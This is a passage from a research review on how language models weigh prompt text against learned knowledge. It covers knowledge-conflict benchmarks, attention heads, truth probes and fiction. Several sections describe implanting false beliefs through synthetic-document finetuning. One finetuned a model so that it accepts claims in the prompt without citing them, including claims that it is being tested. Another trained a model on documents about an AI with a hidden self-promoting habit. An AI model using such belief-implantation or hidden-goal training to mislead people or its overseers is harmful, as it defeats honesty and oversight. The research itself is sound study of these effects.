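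The models had also learned how much to rely on documents. Those finetuned with less relevant documents relied more on memory, which is reasonable if documents often lack the answer. When Longpre and colleagues added documents with substituted answers to the finetuning data, the ratio fell from 27.1 percent to 1.9 percent.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion with ChatGPT, GPT-4 and other models of that period. They first confirmed that swapping names mostly did not change the models' answers. But a swap can produce text such as "Washington D.C. London, USA's capital, has the Washington Monument", which contains good evidence of its own error. So they had ChatGPT write fluent passages supporting false answers. One names Néma as the capital of the Kingdom of France and cites the government's official website. When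 the models were given two such passages and none supporting the correct answer, the memorization ratio was 3.7 percent for ChatGPT and 8.9 percent for GPT-4.

So the studies differed in both the models and the passages, and Xie and colleagues' comparison shows that the passages mattered even with the same models. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, confirmed this on 31 open models, all of which adopted the false answer more often after a coherent passage than after a single sentence, with a median increase of 19 percentage points. However, Xie and colleagues had instructed the models to answer from the evidence provided. A model that answered "Néma" might have come to treat the passage as true, or it might just have followed the instruction.

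When Xie and colleagues supplied one passage for each answer, the ratio rose to 43 percent for ChatGPT and 65 percent for GPT-4. They call this confirmation bias, because the models favoured the answer they remembered more when a passage supported it. But if the two passages are equally convincing, they cancel out, and the model should be as confident in its answer as it was before reading them. A model that was sure of its answer should then almost always keep it. By that standard, the models gave their memories too little weight.

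The effect of order is harder to justify. Llama2-7B kept its remembered answer 33 percent of the time when the supporting passage came first and 83 percent when it came second. For PaLM2, the figures were 39 and 72 percent. GPT-4 was nearly unaffected, at 61 and 63 percent.

### Famous facts and explicit instructions

In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked five newer models 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works. He put a false sentence before each question, such as one naming the wrong director of a film, and varied the rest of the prompt. In one version, the model had answered the question earlier in the conversation, and the user then wrote that a new source disagreed. In two other versions, which he tested on 100 of the questions, he told the model which source to use. The table shows how often each model adopted the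 false answer, in percent.

| Model | False sentence alone | After the model's own answer | Told to use only the document | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99 | 85 | 100 | 8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98 | 84 | 100 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98 | 96 | 100 | 12 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85 | 73 | 100 | 51 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96 | 53 | 100 | 71 |

The first column doesn't fit the odds calculation. Claude adopted 98.7 percent of the false answers even for subjects with the most-viewed Wikipedia pages. One unsupported sentence should not overturn such well-known facts, so Claude was probably treating the question as a test of reading comprehension. The last column supports this, because Claude could still give its remembered answer with the false sentence in the prompt.

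The second column fits better. Claude adopted 95 percent of the false answers about the least-viewed third of the subjects and 72 percent about the most-viewed third. The other models also adopted fewer false answers about well-known subjects, though in Gemini the difference was very small. Without the false sentence, the models had answered only 40 to 62 percent of the questions correctly, and a guess is easier to override than an answer the model has learned well.

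Jeripity Venkata says the model's earlier answer causes the drop from the first column to the second by making the model's memory compete with the sentence. But the second prompt also included the words "new source disagrees," and the first had no similar wording. Those words make it clear that there are two sources and that the model has to decide between them.

Augenstein reports that, for the models her group tested on DynamicQA, manipulated passages changed answers more for fixed facts than for facts that change, such as who holds an office. Whether a fact changes predicted a passage's effect better than the popularity of its subject did. If models weigh evidence, passages should override their memory more easily for changing facts, which are also the facts for which models most need up-to-date documents.

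### When the task calls for one source

In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) treat the choice between the prompt and the model's learned knowledge as part of the task. They first found questions that a model answered the same way regardless of wording. They then used the same questions and passages in five tasks.

| Task | Correct response when the passage contradicts the model |
|---|---|
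| Extract a sentence | Copy it from the passage |
| Answer from the passage | Give the passage's answer |
| Answer from memory | Give the model's own answer |
| Combine memory and passage | Give both answers and explain the contradiction |
| Use two retrieved passages | Give both answers and explain the contradiction |

They also varied how plausible the contradiction was. One question is about how the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, formed. If a model attributes them to a boulder thrown out by an asteroid impact, a plausible passage might attribute them to Mars's gravity, and an implausible one to a dance party. The plausible passages came from datasets of questions with more than one defensible answer.

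Contradictions made little difference when the model only had to extract a sentence, but they lowered scores on the other tasks. The passage influenced GPT-5.2's answers even when it had to answer from memory. Its accuracy was 89.2 percent with a passage that agreed with its memory, 33.7 percent with a plausible contradiction and 71.8 percent with an implausible one. Memory also influenced its answers when it had to answer from the passage, and its accuracy was about 31 points lower with implausible passages than with passages that agreed with its memory.

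A model that weighs evidence should give Martian gravity more weight than a dance party, but these two tasks didn't call for weighing evidence. GPT-5.2 seems to have formed a single judgement from both sources and then had trouble reporting what each one supported by itself. It failed to keep track of where its answer came from, though it wasn't necessarily wrong about Phobos, since the plausible answers are defensible.

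GPT-5.5 did much better in Jeripity Venkata's experiment, adopting only 6 percent of the false answers when told to use its own knowledge. It is a newer model, but the task was also easier, because the prompt warned that the document might contain errors and the document was one false sentence instead of a passage supporting a real alternative. Sun and colleagues found that stronger and weaker instructions changed the scores but not the ranking of the three kinds of passage.

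The same problem can affect models that grade other models' work. Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o check 50 answers against a key, including one about whether people can treat a toothache at home. The answer matched the key's "yes" but repeated the passage's advice to use sandpaper and motor oil. GPT-4o marked it wrong because the advice was dangerous, although the task was only to compare the answer with the key. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, GPT-4o's agreement with human graders was 0.79, and the humans' agreement with each other was 0.90.

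### Wording, repetition and irrelevant text

Fouilhé and colleagues kept the false statement the same and changed only the text that followed it. After "The capital of Poland is London", they either asked "Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:" or had the model complete "Of course, the capital of Poland is". Across 2,000 such prompts about different countries, Qwen3-14B gave the capital it had learned 0 percent of the time in the first format and 95 percent of the time in the second. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 2 and 95 percent.

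This may be reasonable, because the two formats suggest different tasks. A statement followed by "Q:" and "A:" looks like a reading exercise, while "Of course" usually introduces something that everybody knows. But since Qwen3-14B always follows the prompt in the first format and hardly ever does in the second, a single format can't measure how much a model relies on its memory.

As a stricter test of whether models weigh evidence, the researchers inserted about 128 tokens of irrelevant text on plant biology between the false statement and the question. This raised the share of false answers from 29 to 93 percent in Pythia-2.8B, an older open model, but lowered it by as much as 39 percentage points in some newer models. The inserted text contains no evidence about the capital of Poland, so neither change can come from weighing evidence.

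Repeating the falsehood also had a large effect, with two statements of it making Pythia models of every size adopt it 85 to 97 percent of the time. Sun and colleagues found that repeating a longer passage was about as effective at making models follow it as adding an explanation of why it contradicted what they had learned, and sometimes more effective. A verbatim copy in the same prompt adds no evidence for a claim, though hearing the claim from several people would add some.

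Another test by Fouilhé and colleagues suggests that the smallest models hardly process the false statement as a claim. The researchers changed the statement to "The capital of Poland is not London", which should remove any reason to answer "London". This made little difference in Pythia-160M, which was apparently just copying a city name it had recently seen. Negation had more effect in larger models, and it cut the share of "London"-type answers by 42 percentage points in Pythia-12B.

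All 31 models received raw text instead of a formatted conversation and had to answer within ten tokens. These conditions are far from ordinary use, especially for models trained to think before answering. Thinking might help a model detect the conflict and infer what the user wants.

### Outdated code

False statements about capitals are also unlike the documents that models usually receive. In a comparison Augenstein describes, conflicts were rarer with real retrieved documents than in artificial tests, and models rejected the context less often. But real conflicts are common in programming, because software libraries change after a model's training ends.

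Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Lag Behind*, collected 270 changes to popular Python libraries and asked 11 models to write code that used them. One change removed scipy.histogram in favor of numpy.histogram. Given only a short note about each change, the models at least partly adopted it in 74.6 percent of cases, but only 42.6 percent of the code that did so ran successfully. Adding the full documentation raised the share that ran successfully to 66.4 percent. Prompts that asked the models to reason or check their work raised it by about another 11 points, mostly because of the checking.

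Most of these failures don't show memory overriding the prompt. When models didn't adopt a change, they used the old interface in only 16.4 percent of cases and left out the updated function in 42.1 percent. Wrong parameters were a common cause of failure among the programs that adopted the change but didn't run. Of the 270 changes, 97 introduced new functions, which don't contradict anything the models had learned. The models, which included CodeLlama and GPT-4o-mini, are well behind current ones.

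Invented changes create a purer conflict than real ones. In *That's Deprecated!*, Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters solve a programming problem, then told them that a function or operator in their solution was deprecated, meaning that programmers should stop using it. The models mostly kept using it. They were least likely to give up operators such as "+", which makes some sense because Python is very unlikely to remove them, but a programmer given this instruction would normally follow it anyway, or at least question it.

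When Bae and colleagues asked models about capitals and Olympic winners, the larger models relied more on memory. In the programming tasks, however, the two larger models followed the notice more often than the smallest one did. Model size alone therefore doesn't determine how much a model relies on the prompt.

### Heads for memory and heads for context

Attention heads partly show how a model chooses between the two answers. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, measured how much each head in a small model raised the score of the remembered capital relative to the supplied city. They called heads that favoured the remembered capital "memory heads" and heads that favoured the supplied city "in-context heads". In Pythia-1.4B, multiplying the output of one memory head by −0.7 made the model give the supplied city 88 percent of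 the time and the remembered capital 4 percent of the time, but making the model favour the remembered capital was harder.

Before any intervention, Yu and colleagues' models gave the learned capital more often for countries that appeared frequently in the training data. They were also less likely to adopt the prompt's answer when it was a frequently mentioned city, such as Beijing, than when it was an obscure one, such as Palikir. Both results fit the odds calculation, since frequent descriptions of Beijing as China's capital are evidence that it is not Poland's. However, Fouilhé and colleagues found the first pattern in 17 of their 31 models, and it was absent from Qwen3-32B, the largest. Perhaps that model was trained on so much text that it learned even rarely mentioned capitals well.

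Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, traced how GPT-2 XL and GPT-J process a question about a country's capital when the prompt supplies a different city from the one the model learned. Early layers add information about the country and the supplied city to the activations at those words. Attention then carries information about the question to the last position. In the later layers, memory heads retrieve the learned capital while context heads copy the supplied one, and the conflict arises when the two are combined. Switching off selected heads in eight models raised the average share of learned answers from 49.7 to 93.7 percent. Switching off other heads raised the share of supplied answers from 50.3 to 88.8 percent.

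These results suggest that memory and context have separate channels. But *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025) reports that some heads switched from supporting memory to supporting context when the passage changed. The researchers picked the four heads in Gemma-2B whose removal most increased the probability of the supplied answer when the prompt contained a single false sentence. When a coherent paragraph replaced the sentence, removing two of the four lowered that probability instead. Removing one of these heads raised the probability by 13 percentage points with the sentence and lowered it by 17 with the paragraph.

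Removing more heads did not always make the model more likely to give the remembered answer. After a coherent false paragraph, Gemma-2B gave that answer a probability of 3 percent. Removing the head with the largest individual effect raised this to 12 percent, and removing the top three raised it to 24 percent, but removing the top ten raised it only to 14 percent. What a head does depends on the activations it receives from earlier layers, so removing one head can change what later heads do. "Memory head" therefore describes what a head does with a certain kind of prompt, and the head may do something else with another.

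### Does one mechanism weigh the evidence?

Even if no head has a fixed role, a model could have a general internal measure of how far to trust the prompt. Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, looked for one by varying how authoritative a false claim sounded. Qwen2.5-7B gave the false answer about 90 percent of the time after wording such as "The grass is definitely purple", and 14 percent of the time after "There is an unverified rumor that the grass is purple." A model that weighs evidence should show this kind of difference.

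They then used only true claims to find a direction in the activations that distinguished the two wordings. For each pair of prompts with the same false claim, they swapped the activations' values along this direction and changed nothing else. They report the effect as "gap closure", which is the fall in false answers after the confident claim plus the rise after the rumour, divided by the original gap. Suppose the rate of false answers is 90 percent after the confident claim and 10 percent after the rumour, and the swap changes these to 66 and 40 percent. The gap closure is (24 + 30)/80, or about 68 percent.

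The scores were 68 percent for Qwen, 56 percent for a Llama model and 30 percent for an OLMo model, while random directions had almost no effect. A complete reversal would score 200 percent, so each swap moved the answers by only about 15 to 34 percent of the gap on average. The direction is part of how these models respond to authority, but much of the response must depend on something else.

The direction learned from colours also worked poorly on other subjects. On questions about what objects are made of, it closed 9 percent of the gap, while a direction learned from those questions closed 57 percent. In another test with facts about states and countries, a direction learned from one set identified the authority of claims in the other almost perfectly, but changing the activations along it at any one layer hardly affected the answers. Bae and colleagues had a similar problem with probes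 that detect whether an answer comes from memory or from the prompt. When trained on factual questions, these probes were mostly close to chance on code, though they reached 81 percent accuracy at one layer of the largest model.

Irrelevant wording could also weaken the effect of authority. Shih and colleagues added sentences saying that each state or country was itself and telling the model to output each possible answer unchanged. The difference between high and low authority then fell from 45 to 12 percentage points for one set of facts and from 49 to 7 for the other. A general mechanism for judging sources should not lose most of its influence because of such additions. The models seem to have learned several ways of responding to signs of reliability, each of which works for only some prompts.

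This is evidence about how models choose between answers, and it has limited bearing on how they store them. Famous facts are harder for a prompt to override, which fits the uneven-access view, and Qwen3-14B's switch between formats fits the separate-pieces view. But the remembered answer in the Qwen3-14B experiment was the same capital in both formats, and only the model's preference between it and the supplied city changed. A model with one record of Poland's capital could behave this way if it had learned different habits for different kinds of text.

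The persona view explains some of those habits well. A speaker who begins with "Of course" is probably stating common knowledge, a pupil taking a reading test repeats the claims in the passage, and a person who has just given an answer tends to stand by it. But the view does not readily explain why a paragraph about plant cells made Pythia-2.8B three times as likely to accept a false capital, since the paragraph gives almost no information about who is speaking.

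## How models separate fact from fiction

A prompt contradicts what a model has learned only if both are about the same world. A model trained on both novels and atlases therefore has to track which world a question is about.

### True in the stories

*Telling the Tale* (2020) gives an example of how the right answer can depend on context. On a general knowledge test, the right response to "Sherlock Holmes lived on Baker Street" is "true". But if a naive tourist near Baker Street station asks whether this is true, the right answer may be no, because Holmes was fictional. One explanation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls promising, is that the quiz sentence is short for a longer one beginning "In the Holmes stories". The longer sentence is true, but the shorter one is false if taken literally as a claim about London.

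A coherent model can accept "Sherlock Holmes lived in Baker Street" when the sentence is prefixed with "In the Conan Doyle stories" and reject it without the prefix. It would contradict itself if it placed Holmes in Baker Street in one quiz about the stories and in Harley Street in another, or if it told a tourist that Holmes never existed and then suggested looking for his grave. The model also needs real-world knowledge to answer questions about the stories. They are set in a London where Baker Street and the Thames are where they really are, so most real facts also hold in the stories, but the stories' inventions should stay out of answers about the real city.

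The prefix rarely appears in the stories. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Truth in Fiction"*, observes that a storyteller normally purports to be telling the truth about things he knows. A sentence in a detective novel can therefore look just like one in a memoir, so a model learning to predict it has to infer the prefix from the rest of the book or from other texts about the book.

*Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025) reports that models internally represent the difference between real life and fantasy to a greater extent than earlier research had implied. However, the paper is about whether events are probable, improbable or impossible. A detective could rent rooms in Baker Street, so a model needs to know about Sherlock Holmes in particular to recognize that he is fictional.

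A model has no stored knowledge about a newly invented name. *Contrastive Projection* (2026) translates the difference between a model's activations for two prompts into tokens. Nikola Tesla's name produced "alternating", as in alternating current, while the invented name Helena Brandström produced only fragments of the name, such as "Brand". This difference didn't show in the model's output. When the model was asked to complete the height of a mountain, its predictions were almost as certain for the invented Mount Silverhorn (entropy 2.36) as for the real Mount Cook (2.14).

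### Statements that are neither true nor false

A truth probe with only two classes has no suitable class for statements about Mount Silverhorn. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the score of an activation (a, b) was 3(a − 3.5) − (b − 2.5). If "Staakess is in Marbate", a sentence about two places that don't exist, produced the activation (8, 8), its score would be 13.5 − 5.5 = 8. The probe would classify it as true with more confidence than "Tokyo is in Japan", which scored 7.

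In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) show that this happens with real probes. They count a statement as true for a model if what the model has learned gives it enough support, as false if its negation has enough support, and as neither if both lack support. They tested 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters on statements about cities, medicines and the meanings of words. The statements in the "neither" class used computer-generated names such as Staakess.

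The researchers let the older probes abstain by adding conformal prediction, a calibration method that lists every label it can't rule out at a chosen error rate. They counted a statement as "neither" unless the list contained exactly one label. The probes still often confidently classified invented statements as true or false. When asked directly, the models tended to overuse one answer. Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, for example, answered "false" too often.

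Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's own probe combines separate classifiers for true, false and neither, and it examines every token in a sentence instead of only the last. It was better at sorting the statements and at carrying over to new subjects. It also showed that falsehood is not simply the opposite of truth. The "true" and "false" directions had an effective rank of 1.93, close to the maximum of 2, whereas exact opposites would lie on a single line and have an effective rank of 1.

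The researchers also shifted the models' activations along each probe's "true" direction and measured how much more this changed the probability of the correct answer than that of a random answer. The effect was 0.44 standard deviations for the new probe and 0.16 for the difference-of-averages probe. Another older probe reached 0.41 although it classified statements much less reliably, so accuracy was again a poor guide to a probe's effect on the output.

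The meaning of the third signal is less certain. Every "neither" statement contained names that were absent from the models' training data, so the probe may respond to unfamiliar words rather than to a missing truth value. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that the invented statements are stand-ins, and that researchers should check how well they match the way models represent things they haven't learned. They also left out works of fiction. Statements about fiction would help separate the two possibilities, because models have learned a lot about Hogwarts even though it doesn't exist.

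### Familiar fiction and unfamiliar inventions

*Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) adds fictional statements to the same three subjects, such as the statement that Bikini Bottom, the home of the cartoon character SpongeBob, is in the Pacific Ocean. Its framework, P-StaT (Perturbation Stability of Truth), measures how much a model's judgements of facts change when statements that are neither true nor false are counted as true.

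In the behavioural version, they gave 21 open models a true statement, such as "The city of Surat is located in India", and asked whether it was true, false or neither. They then asked again after a list of 100 fictional or invented statements. The retraction rate is the share of the true statements a model accepted at first that it no longer accepted after the list. If a model accepts 200 true statements and then only 98 of them, its rate is 102/200, or 51 percent. The table gives the median rates across the models for two of the subjects.

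| Statements in the list | Cities (%) | Word meanings (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Invented, with names spelled like those in the real statements | 51 | 49 |
| Invented, with names spelled like fictional ones | 53 | 67 |
| Fictional | 27 | 34 |
| Fictional, only those true in their story | 17 | 29 |

Invented statements disturbed the models' judgements much more than fictional ones. Dies and colleagues attribute this to familiarity. The models assigned higher probabilities to the key words in the fictional statements than to those in the invented ones, which suggests that their training data included related text. Spelling probably does not explain the difference, because the invented names had nearly the same frequencies of letter pairs as the names they imitated. Familiarity may help because a model can connect Bikini Bottom with a cartoon and treat Surat separately, whereas a list of unknown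 places does not indicate what kind of text it belongs to.

But a retraction doesn't mean the model has lost the fact. Both "false" and "neither" counted as retractions, and after 100 sentences about places that don't exist, a model could easily answer "neither" to the next one. The prompt also contained no instruction to treat the list as true. Many of the retracted statements were ambiguous or obscure. One was that Lima is in the United States, which is true of the Lima in Ohio, and another was that a violin is a string. As with rewording, the answers that changed most easily were probably often ones the models were unsure of.

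In the other version of the test, the researchers retrained a probe with the fictional or invented statements labelled as true. The retrained probe rejected less than 8 percent of the true statements it had previously accepted. Because the model was unchanged, this result describes the layout of its activations and can't show whether the model's beliefs would change.

### Implanting a false claim

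Synthetic document finetuning is a way of making a model treat a false claim as part of the real world. Researchers have another model write thousands of news articles, textbook passages and other documents in which the claim is true, and then train the model on them as if they were ordinary text. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used 40,000 such documents per claim, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages, to implant 24 false claims in Llama-3.3-70B, one at a time. They then measured how deeply the model believed each claim, using three criteria:

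- Generality: the model uses the claim in related tasks. If it has learned that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, this should affect its code for a smart oven or its estimate of a bakery's maintenance costs.
- Robustness: the model keeps to the claim when told to doubt it, when asked to find errors in a text that contains it, and over four turns of debate with another model.
- Internal representation: probes classify the claim with things the model knows to be true.

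With a persuasive prompt, the model used the claim and passed the first test, but it mostly failed the second because it dropped the claim under pressure. Editing the model's weights directly did poorly on all three tests, while finetuning on documents did well on all three for most claims. The training documents were all in English, but the finetuned models gave the false answers about as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. That is better transfer than models often show for facts learned in one language, and it is hard to explain if the model stores the claim separately for each language. Using more varied documents made little difference to direct questions but greatly improved performance on questions about the claim's consequences.

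Models were inconsistent about trained-in claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. The model had seen the correct law many times in pretraining, and the new documents apparently didn't erase it. The task determined which of the two laws the model used. The separate-pieces view predicts this kind of conflict, though a model could also switch because it plays a more sceptical character as a critic than as a pupil solving a problem.

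More reasoning did little to expose the false claims. When Slocum and colleagues had Qwen3-32B reason for up to 1,200 tokens and question its own knowledge, its position changed in at most 10 percent of cases. In one case, its reasoning included the common advice to bake cakes at 350°F, but its final answer was still 450°F.

The internal evidence is harder to interpret. An ordinary truth probe classed most implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. A persuasive prompt had the same effect, even though the prompted model soon abandoned the claim, so the probe can't be measuring a lasting belief. The researchers therefore ran a harder test. They implanted 20 true and 20 false claims in the smaller Llama-3.1-8B and trained probes specifically to distinguish the false ones from genuine knowledge.

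| Kind of false claim | Example | Could the probes detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | No |
| Event before the training data ends | Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | In 2 of 5 cases |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane | Yes |
| Plain contradiction of basic knowledge | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Yes |

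Slocum and colleagues warn that a probe can detect a claim without detecting disbelief in it. Their probe relied partly on how ordinary a text seemed, and the synthetic documents used words expressing surprise more often than web pages do. The probe may therefore have recognized the documents' style.

### Sources, labels and pretending

Models seem to weigh the authority of a source more when they read a claim in a prompt than when they learn it in training. Slocum and colleagues rewrote their training documents to cite well-known people and institutions, believable invented ones or none at all. The choice made almost no difference to how strongly models believed the claims, although a careful reader would trust an unknown institute less. Replacing technical terms with everyday language weakened belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic. In prompts, models such as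 Qwen2.5-7B followed a confident claim much more often than a rumour.

Even stating outright that a document was false did little to stop models from believing its claims. Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every document explaining that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something untrue. This reduced belief only in claims that contradicted basic knowledge, although the models recognized the documents as false when asked about them. *Negation Neglect* (Mayne, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) found the same effect in newer models, including Kimi K2.5 and GPT-4.1, and also for claims labelled as fictional. Mayne and colleagues argue that training favours representing the claim as simply true. A model can learn the claim together with its negation, but further training tends to undo this.

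Training a model to pretend that a claim is true had a different effect. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on conversations in which the instructions described a false claim, stated that it was false, and told the model to act as if it were true. When they removed the instructions, the model no longer showed any belief in the claim. They suggest that the training changed a part of the model responsible for role-play and left its ordinary truthful character unchanged, as the persona view would predict.

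A simpler possibility is that the instructions already contained the false information, so the model could produce the right replies by following them, and training had little left to change. But putting a summary of the false claim at the top of ordinary documents did not have this protective effect when the claim was plausible. Putting an instruction to pretend there helped only partly, so the conversational format also seems to matter.

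### False facts in the prompt

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, looked for a way to implant claims without training a new model for each one. They placed a false claim in a block of the prompt labelled as facts and asked questions that depended on it. One claim was that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas, and one question asked for a travel itinerary. When the original Qwen3-8B went along with such claims, it nearly always mentioned where they came from. In effect, it answered "according to the facts provided", much as a reader might answer "in the Holmes stories". Attributing a claim to the prompt is a sensible way to handle a conflict with what the model has learned, but it is not the same as believing the claim.

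The researchers then finetuned the model on synthetic documents about many false claims, each preceded by its own claim in the labelled block. Their "belief rate" is the share of responses that act on a claim without mentioning the block in either the answer or the thinking. On simple questions about claims the model had not seen in training, the rate rose from 9 percent to 65 percent after training on 100 claims and to 86 percent after 10,000. Given the claim that Bill Gates founded Apple in 1995, the finetuned model wrote in its thinking, "I remember that Apple was founded in 1995 by Bill Gates". The finetuned model also resisted correction better, still holding to a false claim after two rebuttals in 47 percent of conversations, compared with 0.6 percent for the original model. Models finetuned on a single claim were even more robust.

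The training had less effect on the source of a larger model's answers. Qwen3.6-27B acted on about 90 percent of the claims after training on 1,000 or more, but the share it acted on without citing the prompt was at most 20 percent. Events after the training data ended were also difficult, because the model had no knowledge of its own about them and tended to cite the prompt.

Sutradhar and Roger used a Jacobian lens to check whether the model internally represented the claims as false. The lens translates activations in the middle layers into the words they make more likely in the output. They counted how many of the top ten words at each layer meant something like "false" or "mistaken", in English or Chinese. Just after a false claim, the original model averaged 0.53 such words, compared with 0.007 after a true claim. The finetuned model averaged 0.013 for false claims and 0.010 for true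 ones, so the difference had almost disappeared.

However, it had also faded where it should have remained, on false statements that the researchers put in the prompt without the label. There, the count fell from 1.74 in the original model to between 0.31 and 0.34 in the trained ones. The training may have made the models more likely to accept statements in general, or it may have made the lens less sensitive to disbelief. Fitting a new lens to each trained model gave the same results, which makes a simple fault in the lens less likely. But in the finetuned model, the count for a claim didn't predict whether the model would defend that claim against rebuttals (correlation 0.03).

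Sutradhar and Roger have further doubts about a version they rewarded for acting on a claim without naming its source. This version scored higher, but the reward measured almost the same thing as the belief rate, so the model may only have learned to stop mentioning the prompt. The judge model also had trouble recognizing citations. It passed one response as not citing the prompt even though the response included the phrase "as per the given account". For claims about the model's own situation, such as whether it is being tested, the researchers measured only behaviour and do not claim that the model believes them.

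### Unrelated things that start to seem real

Implanting one false claim can also affect a model's judgement about things the documents never mention. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, call this reality drift. Their test asks whether something is real or fictional and compares the probabilities of the two words:

p = P(real) / (P(real) + P(fictional)).

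Reality separation is the average p for real things minus the average for unreal ones, so a perfect score is 1. Sutradhar and Roger applied the test to 24 pairs of real and famous fictional things, such as Eton College and Hogwarts, and to 24 pairs of real and newly invented ones, such as the mineral olivine and "orrenite".

| Qwen3-8B | Separation, famous fiction | Separation, invented things | Average p, invented things |
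|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.992 | 0.938 | 0.008 |
| Finetuned on one claim (average of 25 models) | 0.925 | 0.620 | 0.343 |
| Finetuned on many claims with the labelled block | 0.985 | 0.842 | 0.116 |

After training on a single false claim, the separation for invented things fell from 0.938 to 0.620. The models became more likely to call an unknown name real, while the average p for real things rose slightly, from 0.946 to 0.963. The documents may have taught them that unfamiliar names in confident prose refer to real things. The model trained on many claims kept more of the distinction, perhaps because its training tied the false claims to the label.

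Famous fiction was affected much more in Nutter and colleagues' main experiment. They trained Qwen3-14B on documents about an AI with a hidden habit, such as promoting itself. The documents also mentioned invented companies and products. Afterwards, the model gave Harry Potter a 55 percent chance of being real, up from 1 percent. Truth probes on the same models instead rated real things as less real, down from 76 to 60 percent, while invented things rose only from 45 to 50. Both methods show the distinction shrinking, but their results differ on whether real or invented things changed more.

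The damage depends on when the training happens. Nutter and colleagues also added such documents before instruction training instead of after it. The resulting model treated the documents' inventions as real, with an average p of about 0.95, but its p for other invented things was only 5 points higher than a comparison model's. A model can therefore treat a particular fiction as real and still treat others as invented.

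This may help answer a question from an online discussion of *Negation Neglect*. If labels get lost in training, would a model learn from a novel that the singer Ed Sheeran won an Olympic medal, provided nobody ever wrote that he didn't? Models train on a great deal of fiction, yet the original Qwen3-14B was almost certain that Harry Potter isn't real. But many reviews and articles describe Harry Potter as a character in a book, which supplies the prefix that the novels leave out. A false claim about a real person in a little-discussed novel would better test whether models learn the prefix from the story itself, because other texts wouldn't supply it.

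## Whether role-play changes what a model internally treats as true

A model playing a flat-earther will say the Earth is flat. Under the weak form of the persona view, its activations will still mark the claim as false, while under the strong form they will mark it as true. To test which is right, most researchers fit a truth direction to statements presented outside any role, then apply it to the model's activations during role-play.

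### Early evidence for a stable signal

Marks and Tegmark gave good reason to think such a direction could be general. In the LLaMA-2 models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", classified statements about the meanings of Spanish words as true or false with more than 95 percent accuracy, though the two subjects have almost nothing in common except that some of the statements are true. The direction did not just measure how probable the text was. After "The city of Paris is not in", the 70-billion-parameter model gave "France" the highest probability of any country, although it makes the sentence false. Probes trained to tell probable from improbable text did worse than chance at separating true statements from false ones in some datasets where truth and probability conflict.

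In the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction that separated true from false statements containing "larger than" was opposite to the one for statements containing "smaller than". In the 70-billion-parameter model, a single direction separated true from false statements of both kinds.

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) suggest why learning to predict text could produce a truth direction. They trained a one-layer network on text in which true statements tend to appear with other true statements, and false ones with other false ones. The network first memorized the facts and only later learned to separate true from false, which improved its predictions. Such a direction indicates what kind of text the model is reading, so when a speaker's claims conflict with the facts, it could track either one.

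In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) finetuned eight older open models on 12 sets of questions to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it contained the name Bob. They trained probes on Alice's prompts, where the model's answer is also the right one, and applied them to Bob's. Probes in the middle layers usually still gave the right answer, but those in later layers sometimes gave Bob's wrong answer.

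The researchers scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random true example above a random false one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). In the hardest test, they trained probes on Alice's easy questions and applied them to Bob's difficult ones. The best method scored 0.79. For comparison, a probe trained on Bob's answers scored 0.53 and one trained on the right answers in Alice's prompts scored 0.87, so the best method recovered about three quarters of the difference between them. When the difficulty didn't change, it recovered 89 percent.

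Some of Bob's mistakes depend on the right answer. He accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high, and a model can hardly judge that without working out the true sum. But the result also held for mistakes that don't depend on the right answer. When asked whether a city lies in the northern hemisphere, Bob answers according to whether it is east of Greenwich, and the best method still recovered 92 percent of the difference on that task, even on difficult questions. The bigger limitation is that Bob is little more than a name paired with one kind of error, so these models had no worldview of his to represent.

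### A conversation that inverts the direction

Richer roles can give the opposite result. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, followed a truth direction through whole conversations, mainly in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They asked yes-or-no questions, supplied each possible answer in turn, and recorded the activations as the model processed the word "Yes" or "No". The fitted direction gives each answer a score, and the margin for a question is

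margin = score of the right answer − score of the wrong answer.

In a made-up example, the question is "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" If "No" scores 4 and "Yes" scores −3, the margin is 4 − (−3) = 7. A negative margin means the direction scores the wrong answer as truer than the right one. The researchers added up the margins over each set of questions.

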